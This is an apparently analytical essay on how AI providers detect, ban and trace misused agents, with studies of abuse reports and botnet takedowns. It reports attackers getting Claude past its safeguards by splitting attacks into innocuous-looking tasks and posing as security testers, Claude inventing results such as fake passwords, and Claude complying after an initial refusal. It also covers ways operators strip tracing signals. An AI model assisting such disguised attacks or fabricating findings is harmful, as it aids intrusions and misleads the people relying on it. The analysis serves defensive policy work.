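Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported on the same page in January for the previous six months.

The total covers chatbot users as well as API customers and includes every kind of breach, so its eightfold rise doesn't mean that dangerous agents increased eightfold. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, for example, lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. The total also counts accounts rather than people, and a single reselling network can lose thousands of accounts at once. Better detection and customer growth could also have raised the total.

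In the same six months, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the number appealed. The overturned bans equal less than 0.4 per cent of all bans, but that is not an error rate, because someone who loses a throwaway account has little reason to appeal and some customers with a good case probably don't either.

OpenAI has also banned customers by mistake, which stops any useful agents they run as completely as a justified ban would. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on its customer forum, a support employee refers to a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026 that the company had since reported as resolved. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, an employee acknowledges that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts, possibly in the same event.

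### Three operations that used agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests.

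Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a weakness and preparing an attack, while the human work took two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its findings.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, and says it eventually did so because the activity was sustained. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Far more data went into the model than came out as text, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown, but the group had time to get into several networks.

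Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans cut those accounts off from Claude but could not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered. There was evidence that the group had handed some of its network access to other teams.

The second operation was a political hacking campaign in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist working alone used a group of agents against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist collected API keys that companies had accidentally left in public software packages, then rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys alone. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign but doesn't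 explain how it was detected. Cancelling a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it until they replace it.

The third operation looked more like an agent left running on a private server. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates scheduled 13 agents to collect military and policy documents from public websites. Other agents searched security products for unknown flaws, and one of these projects found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some of the work continued while the group's members were away. Anthropic banned their accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but does not say how long the operation lasted or what led it to the group.

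Guru and colleagues looked at a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80 per cent involved misuse of Claude Code. Most were used to get help developing tools such as malware, and only 54 were used to move through a network after a break-in. The share the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though they accept better detection may explain part of the increase.

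The analysis also shows why dangerous agents can be hard to identify. The Chinese espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The group stood out because its software linked the techniques together with little human involvement. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect that pattern directly.

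### What a suspension achieves

A determined customer can return quickly after a ban. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the network that relayed the requests. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

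That customer ran a business with many users, but one person can also keep spare accounts. Someone in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts with a program that produced fake political news in fixed batches. Anthropic banned them and, expecting the person to come back, built detection based on the program's behavior. This is more useful than blocking a name or email address, because to return undetected the operator has to change how the program works as well as open a new account.

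A careless operator is much less likely to go to that trouble, and may first learn that something is wrong when their key is rejected. If they switch to another provider, the new provider normally won't know about the ban.

### When a provider tells the police

The biggest test of voluntary reporting involved a person using a chatbot rather than an agent. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

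Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). They chose only the ban because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold at the time.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT because she had a second account, which OpenAI's system for finding repeat offenders missed. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the company discovered the account only after the police released her name. OpenAI then gave it to investigators.

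OpenAI had changed its referral criteria some months before the letter. Under the newer policy, the company can alert the police even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of its automated systems' thresholds. Global News reported that the case had led to calls for regulation. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police would still have had to decide how to respond.

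With a lower threshold, OpenAI will also pass on more conversations from people who would never have hurt anyone. Known images of child abuse are much easier to handle, because software can match a file to a fingerprint. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from such matches. Software can't identify an intention to commit violence this way, so reviewers have to interpret what a person writes.

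The revised policy concerns violence against people, so it would apply to few of the agent incidents reported so far. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities in several hacking cases, but it decides case by case whether to do so.

When police approach OpenAI first, its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account information and other non-content records in the first half of 2026, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. The policy isn't meant for private litigants, so someone like Shambaugh could not use it to learn a customer's name.

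### Limits on third-party agent software

Providers can also restrict a particular kind of software, whether or not the customer using it has caused harm. Google, for example, locked out people who ran OpenClaw through consumer subscriptions, most likely because of cost. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that a very active agent would use $75 of model access a day, or roughly $2,250 a month, while some of the customers Google locked out were paying $250 a month. The estimate uses API prices, not Google's own costs, but a flat fee works only if most people use far less than the maximum, and an agent can run day and night.

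A rule about subscriptions does little for safety by itself. An operator can switch to an API key, pay for each request, and give the agent the same tools and permissions as before, although some may run it less often because of the higher bill.

Providers do have a safety reason to be wary of such software. Anthropic lists OpenClaw installations among the systems that opportunistic attackers manipulate with hidden instructions. An attacker who gets a model key this way can use the model at the owner's expense. A provider could reduce that risk without banning the software, by limiting spending on new keys or warning owners about unusual use.

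With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced another restriction to stop competitors from copying its models. New API accounts cannot alter the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a long conversation. Rivals had used such changes to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which they could use to train their own models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing this, but it also argues that copied models lack Claude's safeguards. The restriction may inconvenience harmless agent software that shortens or rewrites old messages to save space.

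### Cases that providers miss or never see

Threat reports are a poor guide to how often providers detect and stop misuse. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are notable and novel, not typical, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. A company also can't describe misuse it hasn't found. The reports contain some unflattering details, which makes them more credible. In one surveillance case linked to Chinese security agencies, Anthropic found that Claude had refused a request and then complied when the user asked again. In a related case, Claude had complied over many sessions without any intervention.

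Other people besides MJ Rathbun's operator have split work between providers, which leaves each company with only part of the record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted in October that the people the company banned increasingly appeared to use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) made a similar point in February about a Chinese influence operator. Chocron and colleagues cite an attack in which one person used Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Once one company notices something, it can partly make up for these gaps by sharing what it finds with others, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case.

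A provider may also have little to investigate if it has promised a customer "zero data retention", which means it does not keep prompts and replies after processing them. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but if it misses something, nobody can read the conversation later. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content, and after the bans in May its users continued to reach Claude through partners offering zero retention. Anthropic now argues that access to its most advanced biology capabilities should depend on keeping some data and checking who the users are.

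Retention also matters to victims, because without a log linking each request to an account, a provider may be unable to find the conversation behind even a precise and well-founded complaint. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps such a log for at least a limited time.

When people run open-weight models themselves, the provider has no requests to examine. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design and program a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, with access to data from about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on models installed on local machines. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the engineering but did not affect the platform, which was already in use.

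## Experiments on tracing agents and reporting abuse

A victim can usually describe what an agent did and when, and a model provider may have the conversation that led to it. Matching the two is hard because the provider handles many similar conversations at once. Chocron and colleagues tested a matching method that plants a recognisable signal where the agent will read it. Other researchers have run field experiments on the more familiar approach of emailing a website's host or owner to ask them to deal with a problem.

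### How a planted signal works

In the researchers' design, the victim reports the agent to an "authority", such as a police force or a company that has registered with the provider. The authority puts a signal, which the researchers call a "canary", into something the agent is about to read and notes the time. The agent's software then sends the canary to the model with the rest of the conversation. The authority gives the provider the canary and the time, and the provider searches for the canary in sessions (continuous runs of requests from one agent) that were active around then. If a match identifies an account, the provider can warn or suspend the customer, or disclose the account details if the law allows it.

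In the MJ Rathbun case, the matplotlib maintainers could have put a random string of characters in a comment on the agent's code. The agent read such comments, so the string would soon have reached whichever provider it was using. But Shambaugh could not have requested a search for the string himself. An authority would have had to take up his complaint and ask several providers, because the operator switched between them.

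Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to guess where they will go next. If an agent is working through a company's staff list, for example, the authority could plant a signal in the next employee's profile and record when something opens it. This indirect method is easiest with an agent that keeps returning to the same place and hardest with one that only prefers a certain kind of target. The experiments did not fully test it.

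Model developers can already hide statistical marks in the text their models produce, but those marks identify only the model, which thousands of customers may use. A signal in the agent's input is more useful for identifying the customer because the provider logs it with the account that sent it.

### Exact text and meaning

The simplest signal is a random string, which the provider can find with an ordinary text search. When the agent's software passed messages on unchanged, this method found almost every marked conversation with almost no false matches, because a long random string is very unlikely to appear by chance. It should work well for tracing agents run by careless operators, who have no reason to tamper with what their agents read.

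Even harmless software can lose the string, because many web agents strip a page down before sending it to the model. The researchers tried seven common ways of doing this and found that strings in a page's visible text usually survived, while those in hidden parts often disappeared. Even with the harshest method, in which a language model extracted the content, every type of visible signal got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

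A malicious operator's software might reword incoming text, so the researchers also tested signals based on meaning, such as a way of speaking, a recurring topic or the kind of website a page resembles. A small classifier looks for these signals in the logged sessions. Because any one signal can occur naturally, the authority picks several at random from a longer list and plants them together. The provider counts a session as a match only when it finds at least *m* of the *k* planted signals. Staff then review the best matches before anyone takes action.

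Attempts to remove the signals had some success but often damaged the agent's own work, because the signals were in material it needed.

### Results in three settings

The conversation tests used chats and forum threads written by a language model, covering 21 harmless scenarios, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams. For the web tests, the researchers added signals to pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The cyber tests were the most realistic in one respect, because a working agent had to break into 15 small websites, each with a deliberate flaw and a hidden code to find.

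A revised version of the paper reports that, with five meaning-based signals planted, the method matched about 96 to 97 per cent of marked sessions in all three settings, but false matches varied much more from one setting to another.

| Setting | Test material | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Same rate applied to 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations | 1.5% | 1,500 |
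| Web | Archived English web pages (10,000 in the first version) | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Cyber | 15 purpose-built websites; 150 unmarked sessions kept for testing | 3.6% | 3,600 |

A large provider could easily have 100,000 sessions in the period it searches. Even at the best of these rates, its staff would have to rule out 1,500 innocent sessions to find the one they wanted.

The results for web pages were more encouraging in the first version of the paper, from May 2026. None of about 7,000 unmarked pages produced a false match when the provider required at least two of five signals. The revision used a different set of properties, so the results are not directly comparable. The evidence is also limited, because zero false matches in 7,000 pages is compatible with a true rate of roughly 400 per million.

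### How requiring more matches helps

Suppose each property appears by chance in 10 per cent of sessions, independently of the others. The probability that an unmarked session contains at least *m* of the *k* chosen properties is a binomial sum:

P = Σ C(k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k − i), for i from m to k

Here *p* is 0.1, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* properties from *k*. If the provider requires three out of three, the probability is 0.1^3, or 1,000 false matches per million sessions. If it requires seven out of nine, the sum is 36 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^2 + 9 × 0.1^8 × 0.9 + 0.1^9, or about 3 per million.

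The larger set also makes it easier to find the right session. If the provider has a 90 per cent chance of recognising each planted signal, again independently, it will find 73 per cent of marked sessions when it requires all three of three signals, and about 95 per cent when it requires at least seven of nine. However, it is hard to fit nine signals into a short comment or email without making it read oddly.

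These figures assume that the properties are independent, which is often false because related properties occur together. For example, a page with a countdown clock is also more likely to say that only three items are left. Suppose 1 per cent of sessions involve a type of website on which each of the nine properties appears half the time. Each property could still have an overall rate of 10 per cent, but the seven-out-of-nine rule would produce about 900 false matches per million instead of 3.

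The cyber tests show signs of this problem. At the setting the researchers chose, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible properties in an unmarked session, or 22.5 per cent. If the properties were independent, a rule requiring five out of seven would wrongly match about 0.8 per cent of unmarked sessions. The measured rate was 3.8 per cent, nearly five times as high. The same rule found every marked session, but the published percentages suggest there were only 32. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each option performed, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

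An authority could reduce the false matches by planting a fresh set of signals later and asking which accounts matched both times. At the 1.5 per cent false-match rate for conversations, 100,000 innocent accounts would produce 1,500 false matches in the first round but only about 23 after the second, if the errors were independent. The errors might not be independent, since a customer whose agent always reads the same kind of page could innocently match twice.

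### Limits of the tracing tests

The conversations were synthetic, and language models also inserted the meaning-based signals into the web pages and the cyber targets. Real customers' sessions are likely to be more varied, with several languages, long documents and half-finished tasks in the same log. The researchers used only a few families of models and say future work should test combinations of different ones.

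The researchers also acted as the provider and timed exact-text searches on up to 13,000 sessions. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. A provider could divide a larger search among many machines if it were willing to. The design assumes that the provider keeps logs, searches them honestly and does not warn the customer. A provider that has promised zero data retention may have no logs to search.

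Tracing could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. A government could plant a signal in a page about a banned political group, claim that an agent had attacked the site, and ask a provider to identify whose agent had read the page. The researchers propose accepting requests only from registered authorities and recording each request. This makes misuse easier to discover, but it doesn't help much if a registered authority is misusing the system.

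Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may belong to another victim if the intruder is using a stolen key. But in the Hugging Face intrusion, just knowing which company to ask would have helped.

The method does not work when operators run the model themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for suitable hardware at $5 to $8 an hour for a larger model and $1 to $2 for a smaller one. Running the smaller model continuously for a month would cost roughly $720 to $1,440. That is probably too expensive for a hobbyist with a $5 server, but it is less than the $2,250 a month that Bollinger and colleagues' estimate implies for a very active agent on a hosted model. The smaller model may do the work less well, however. The operator still needs a cloud host, so a victim can send the host an abuse report.

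### Testing whether reports get websites cleaned up

The best experiments on abuse reports concern hacked websites. An attacker breaks into an ordinary site and uses it to infect visitors' computers, often without the owner's knowledge. Researchers can report some of these sites, leave others unreported, and compare how many in each group the owners or hosts clean up.

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether reporting malware speeds up its removal. They used sites that members of the public had submitted over two months in autumn 2011 to StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malicious software. One day after a detailed report, 32 per cent of the sites were clean, compared with 13 per cent of sites that received no report. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 per cent. Reports with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well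 as no report, and a second report from another source made no difference.

The experiment covered 161 sites, with only about 50 in each of the two groups compared here. With groups that small, the 17-point gap after 16 days could be mostly luck, but the early gap is more convincing. The unreported group also shows how many sites become clean without any report from researchers, so the reports can't be credited with the whole 62 per cent.

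*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects cleanup. Under industry guidelines, hosts should consider the sender's reputation when prioritizing complaints, and one Dutch internet provider kept a category of "trusted complainers". If hosts follow this advice closely, an unknown victim of an agent would be at a disadvantage.

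The researchers had a private feed of sites infected by Asprox, a botnet spreading malware and scams. Nobody had yet reported these sites. The researchers randomly assigned 486 of them to receive no report or a report from one of three senders: an individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware. Apart from the sender and a link to an advice page, the reports were worded the same. Each went to both the host and the site's owner and gave the malicious web address, the server's internet address, the time of detection and a description of what the malware did. The researchers then tracked each site for 16 days.

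Asprox changed its behaviour partway through, so the researchers analysed the two waves separately.

| Sender of the report | Sites in first wave | Clean after 16 days | Sites in second wave | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual with a Gmail address | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| Delft University of Technology | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

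Reports clearly helped. In the second wave, reported sites became clean at 2.3 to 2.5 times the rate of unreported ones. But neither wave showed a statistically significant difference between senders. StopBadware did best in the first wave, but with around 20 sites per group, only a very large difference would have been detectable. In the second wave, with about 60 sites per sender, the Gmail user did as well as StopBadware. This is reasonably good evidence that a stranger with a well-written report can get sites cleaned up, though a trusted sender could still have a smaller advantage.

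Cleanup was less common in the second wave, probably because the infection had become harder for hosts to find and confirm. The advice pages did not help much. Only 9 per cent of hosts and 7 per cent of owners opened the pages that the researchers could track. The hosts that opened them had cleaned 54 per cent of their sites within three days, compared with 29 per cent for the others, but over the full 16 days the difference was not significant. The hosts that opened the pages may have been more diligent anyway.

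### Reaching the owner directly

The largest study, *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016), covers 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. To alert owners, Google sometimes labelled the site in search results. For sites that could infect visitors, it also showed a warning in the browser and emailed the contact address in the public register of domain names. Owners who had signed up for Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners, could also receive a direct message with examples of the harmful code.

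A search label alone led to cleanup in 43.4 per cent of cases, and a label combined with a browser warning and an email did so in 54.6 per cent. When owners received a direct message through Search Console, the cleanup rate was 76.8 per cent for sites with only a search label and 82.4 per cent for those that also had browser warnings. Owners who got the message also repaired their sites faster. Among those who asked Google to recheck an infectious site and eventually passed, half had passed within three days if they got the message and within eight days if they did not.

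The study was observational, and Google left no group of owners entirely uninformed. Owners who sign up for Search Console may also look after their sites better. Li and colleagues checked this using registered owners who received no direct message because of how Google's detection systems worked. After two weeks, these owners had cleaned up only about 4 percentage points more of their sites than unregistered owners. Most of registered owners' advantage therefore seems to come from the message, although the detection systems that sent messages may have caught slightly different problems.

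Warnings did not reach or persuade some owners. About 40 per cent of the sites were still infected when the study ended, and had been for a median of four months. At least 12 per cent of sites were hacked again within 30 days of being cleaned, often because the owner had removed the harmful code without fixing the weakness that let the attacker in.

Hosting companies rarely filled this gap on their own. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers set up vulnerable websites with 22 hosting companies and simulated five kinds of attack on each. Over 25 days, only one company contacted the researchers about a possible problem, even though free tools could have detected the infections.

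Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, combined a notification experiment with interviews about hacked websites. The title points to a problem for anyone sending genuine warnings, which arrive among many fake ones.

### What carries over to a rented server

Li and colleagues excluded sites that existed only for malicious purposes, so their cleanup rates apply to customers who are themselves victims. The owner of a hacked site wants the malware gone, as does the host. But when an agent causes harm, the customer who set it up may want to keep it running.

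A careless operator is fairly similar to the owner of a hacked site, and would probably stop the agent after a clear warning. The Search Console results suggest that the warning should go through a channel the operator already uses. Cloud hosts and model API providers already have such channels for sending customers bills and service notices.

Hosts could also warn customers before anything goes wrong, for example when an agent's control panel is open to the internet. Li and colleagues cite a trial of such warnings for Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Researchers emailed the contacts for vulnerable servers, and within eight days 39.5 per cent of those notified had fixed the problem, compared with 26.8 per cent of those not notified. The improvement is worthwhile because sending an email takes little effort, but most recipients had still not fixed the problem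 by then.

If the operator is malicious, a warning is not enough, and the host has to suspend the server and lose the customer's payments. None of these cleanup rates measures how often hosts would do that. Çetin and colleagues counted suspended pages as still infected because the harmful file might remain on the server. This was a sensible rule for measuring cleanup, but their results therefore leave out some of the cases in which a host took the step an agent's victim would want.

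Harm from an agent can also be harder to confirm than a hacked page. A host's staff can open a reported web address and look for malware, but by the time they read a complaint about password guessing, the agent may have moved on to another target. They would then have to compare the victim's log with their own traffic records. A useful report would therefore include the server's internet address, exact times with the time zone, a few lines of the log and a plain description of the harm. Vasek and Moore's finding that detailed reports work better supports this, though they tested descriptions of malware, not records of an attack.

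Abuse reports also take effect more slowly than many agents act. In the second wave of the sender experiment, half of the reported sites that became clean did so within about three days, but more than half of all reported sites were still infected after 16 days. A report to MJ Rathbun's host would have come too late to prevent the blog post, but it might have stopped the agent sooner. Reporting would have been more useful against an attack that lasted for weeks, like the one on the European telecommunications company.

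To measure how well abuse reports stop agents, researchers would need a comparison group, because some agents stop without a report when the operator notices a problem or the credit runs out. Leaving cases unreported for comparison would be hard to justify, because real victims would go without help. Researchers could instead report every case and randomly vary the amount of evidence, the recipient or the follow-up.

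A random string planted on a web page could make an abuse report useful to a model provider as well as to a host. The provider may have no legal duty to accept such a report, and could do little with one if it had nothing to search for. If an agent kept visiting a shop's page, the shop owner could plant a string there and send the provider the string and the time of the visit. The provider could then search for the string and warn its customer without telling the shop owner who the customer was. It would still need to check the complaint before suspending anyone, because the string shows only that an agent read the page. A dishonest shop owner could plant a string and report every agent that came to compare prices.

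## What botnet takedowns achieved

A takedown is a coordinated action that disables the machines, domain names or accounts an abusive operation relies on, whereas an abuse report is a request for one company to deal with one customer. Most of the evidence on takedowns comes from botnets, which are sets of hijacked computers that one controller directs, typically to send spam or steal passwords. The controller sends instructions from command-and-control servers, and a botnet that loses contact with them usually stops doing harm.

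Since 2008, companies, courts and police forces have repeatedly cut botnets off from the servers that control them and counted the spam or infected machines before and after. Nobody left a similar botnet alone for comparison, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. But when a botnet that has sent spam for years stops within three days of a takedown, the takedown is probably the cause.

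### Spam botnets from 2008 to 2010

The first large takedown happened in November 2008, without a court's involvement. McColo was a hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several spam botnets, among them Rustock. After the reporter Brian Krebs exposed what McColo was hosting, the two network companies that connected it to the internet cut it off. Worldwide spam fell by about 75 per cent.

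McColo then got back online for several hours, during which observers saw up to 15 megabits of traffic a second, probably because Rustock's controllers were moving their operation to Russia. The infected computers were still checking for commands, so the controllers only had to direct them to new servers. Spam rose by 60 per cent between January and June 2009, and Rustock was one of the main sources.

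Mega-D, which at its peak sent 32 per cent of the world's spam, survived two interventions. In October 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission traced its owners and had their assets frozen, but the botnet was still sending spam a year later. Studies of spammers' payments are a better guide to whether losing money stops abuse. In November 2009 the security company FireEye disabled Mega-D's command-and-control servers with the voluntary help of dozens of internet providers, domain registrars and non-profits such as Shadowserver. The spam had stopped by the third day, but by the sixteenth it was above its old level. The FBI arrested the operator a year after the takedown.

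In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown controllers of the Waledac botnet in Virginia, and a judge ordered 277 domain names cut off before the controllers knew about the case. The effect is hard to measure because Waledac sent only about 1 per cent of the world's spam. The order also left its computers able to pass instructions among themselves. Mozi, a later botnet with a similar design, still had many active machines nearly two years after its takedown.

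### Rustock and the Coreflood stop command

The second attempt to take down Rustock was more thorough because the botnet had recovered after the McColo shutdown. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order in Washington state, and US marshals helped it seize servers from hosting companies in several cities on the same day. The operation disabled 96 servers and blocked the backup domain names that infected machines would have tried next. The security company Symantec found that worldwide spam fell by about one-third, and Rustock did not recover. Microsoft still did not know who controlled the botnet, and in July it offered $250,000 for information.

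A month after the Rustock seizure, the US government went further with Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details. The Justice Department filed suit in Connecticut against 13 unnamed defendants and obtained a restraining order under laws that let courts halt ongoing fraud and illegal interception. The FBI seized five command-and-control servers and 29 domain names under separate warrants.

The stop command worked because computers infected with Coreflood regularly contacted a command-and-control server for instructions. The court allowed the government to redirect those requests to a substitute server run by a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium. When a computer in the United States contacted the substitute, it sent back Coreflood's built-in exit command. The program stayed on the disk and started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, so the substitute had to resend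 the command each time. Meanwhile, internet providers used the logged addresses to warn the owners.

Within about ten days, daily requests from infected computers in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. The drop overstates the clean-up, because a program that has exited stops sending requests even if it is still on the disk. Removing the program was more intrusive, and the FBI did so only for owners who agreed in writing.

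### Emotet's return and RedVDS

In January 2021 police forces from eight countries took over several hundred servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that sold other criminals access to infected networks. In April, German police used those servers to send an update that removed the program from infected machines. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations, says the takedown reduced the use of Emotet to deliver ransomware. It does not mention that Emotet came back in November 2021. Its operators rebuilt it using computers infected with Trickbot, a second botnet that Microsoft had disrupted under a court order in October 2020.

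The recent operation closest to the case of a private agent targeted RedVDS, which rented cheap, disposable Windows cloud desktops to criminals. Its customers used them for phishing and payment fraud, and used generative AI to pick targets and write messages. In January 2026 Microsoft and police in the United States, Britain and Germany seized RedVDS's infrastructure and took down its marketplace and customer portal. Microsoft links RedVDS to about $70 million in reported US fraud losses since March 2025, but gives no figures for fraud after the takedown.

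| Operation | Who acted, and under what power | What they disabled | Measured effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Two network suppliers, by ending their service | The host's internet connection | Worldwide spam down about 75% | Spam was rising again by early 2009 |
| Mega-D, 2008 | Federal Trade Commission, with an asset freeze | The owners' access to money | No lasting effect on the botnet | Still sending spam in 2009 |
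| Mega-D, 2009 | FireEye, with voluntary help from providers | Command-and-control servers | The botnet's spam stopped within three days | 16 days |
| Waledac, 2010 | Microsoft, with a court order | 277 domain names | Hard to measure | Microsoft gained permanent ownership of the names |
| Rustock, 2011 | Microsoft and US marshals, with a court order | 96 servers and backup domain names | Worldwide spam down about one-third | The botnet did not recover |
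| Coreflood, 2011 | FBI and Justice Department, with a restraining order and warrants | Five servers, 29 names and the running program | US requests for orders down almost 90% | No return on a similar scale |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police in eight countries, under national powers | Several hundred servers | The botnet stopped operating | About ten months |
| RedVDS, 2026 | Microsoft and police, through court action and seizures | Servers, marketplace and customer portal | None published | Unknown |

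Rustock and Coreflood, the two large botnets that stayed down, lost their servers and backup domain names at the same time. The controllers of the botnets hosted at McColo kept a way to reach their machines, and Emotet's controllers borrowed one from someone else. With so few cases, other differences could explain the results, including how much the controllers wanted to continue.

### What happened to the infected computers

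Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008, is the best-documented case of a botnet whose machines stayed infected after its controllers lost access to them. Every day, each infected computer generated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The controllers could send new orders by registering any one of those names, so the defenders had to block them all. In early 2009 Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. Small mistakes on two occasions that March let the controllers update some machines to a new version, which generated 50,000 names a day. Even so, the group largely succeeded, and the controllers later abandoned the botnet.

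*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how quickly the machines disappeared afterwards. It used almost six years of records from servers that the defenders had set up at the blocked names to log every computer that connected. A single computer can appear under many internet addresses over a week, especially in Germany, where home connections typically got a new address every day. The study therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour and compared trends across 62 countries.

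After the peak, the number of infected machines in each country followed a simple curve:

N(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − T))

Here *H* is the number at the peak, *T* is the week of the peak and *γ* is the weekly rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009, or a fall of 37 per cent a year, so a typical country needed about a year and a half to halve its infections. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the defenders had taken control. The researchers found that people were apparently cleaning up infected machines even more slowly than they were replacing Windows XP computers.

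Some countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers were infected and helped those customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. A test comparing countries with and without a centre gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the centres made no difference, a gap at least as large would arise by chance about half the time. Only a handful of countries had centres, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre said that much of the country's response came before it opened. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything, but ignoring it was risky. By one count, 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker, though the overlap was 6 per cent when the researchers compared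 the two lists day by day.

### Six weeks of relief from attacks for hire

The best recent study of takedowns, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), covers booters, websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a few dollars a month. It examines two waves of seizures by the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police. On 14 December 2022 police took 49 domain names from 48 of the largest booters, about half of all those operating. On 5 May 2023 they took 13 more from 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized once.

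After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours. The operators mostly bought a similar domain name with a different ending and announced it on the messaging service Telegram. But the replacement sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, which suggests that many customers did not follow them.

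The number of attacks recovered anyway. The researchers compared four independent counts of attacks, using a regression model that allowed for the long-term trend and the time of year. The estimated change in weekly attacks is e^b − 1, where *b* is the model's coefficient for the first wave. In the first row of the table, *b* is −0.4991, which means a fall of 39 per cent.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall estimated by the model |
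|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers run by Cambridge University | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, a second set of decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Customers of the security company NETSCOUT | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

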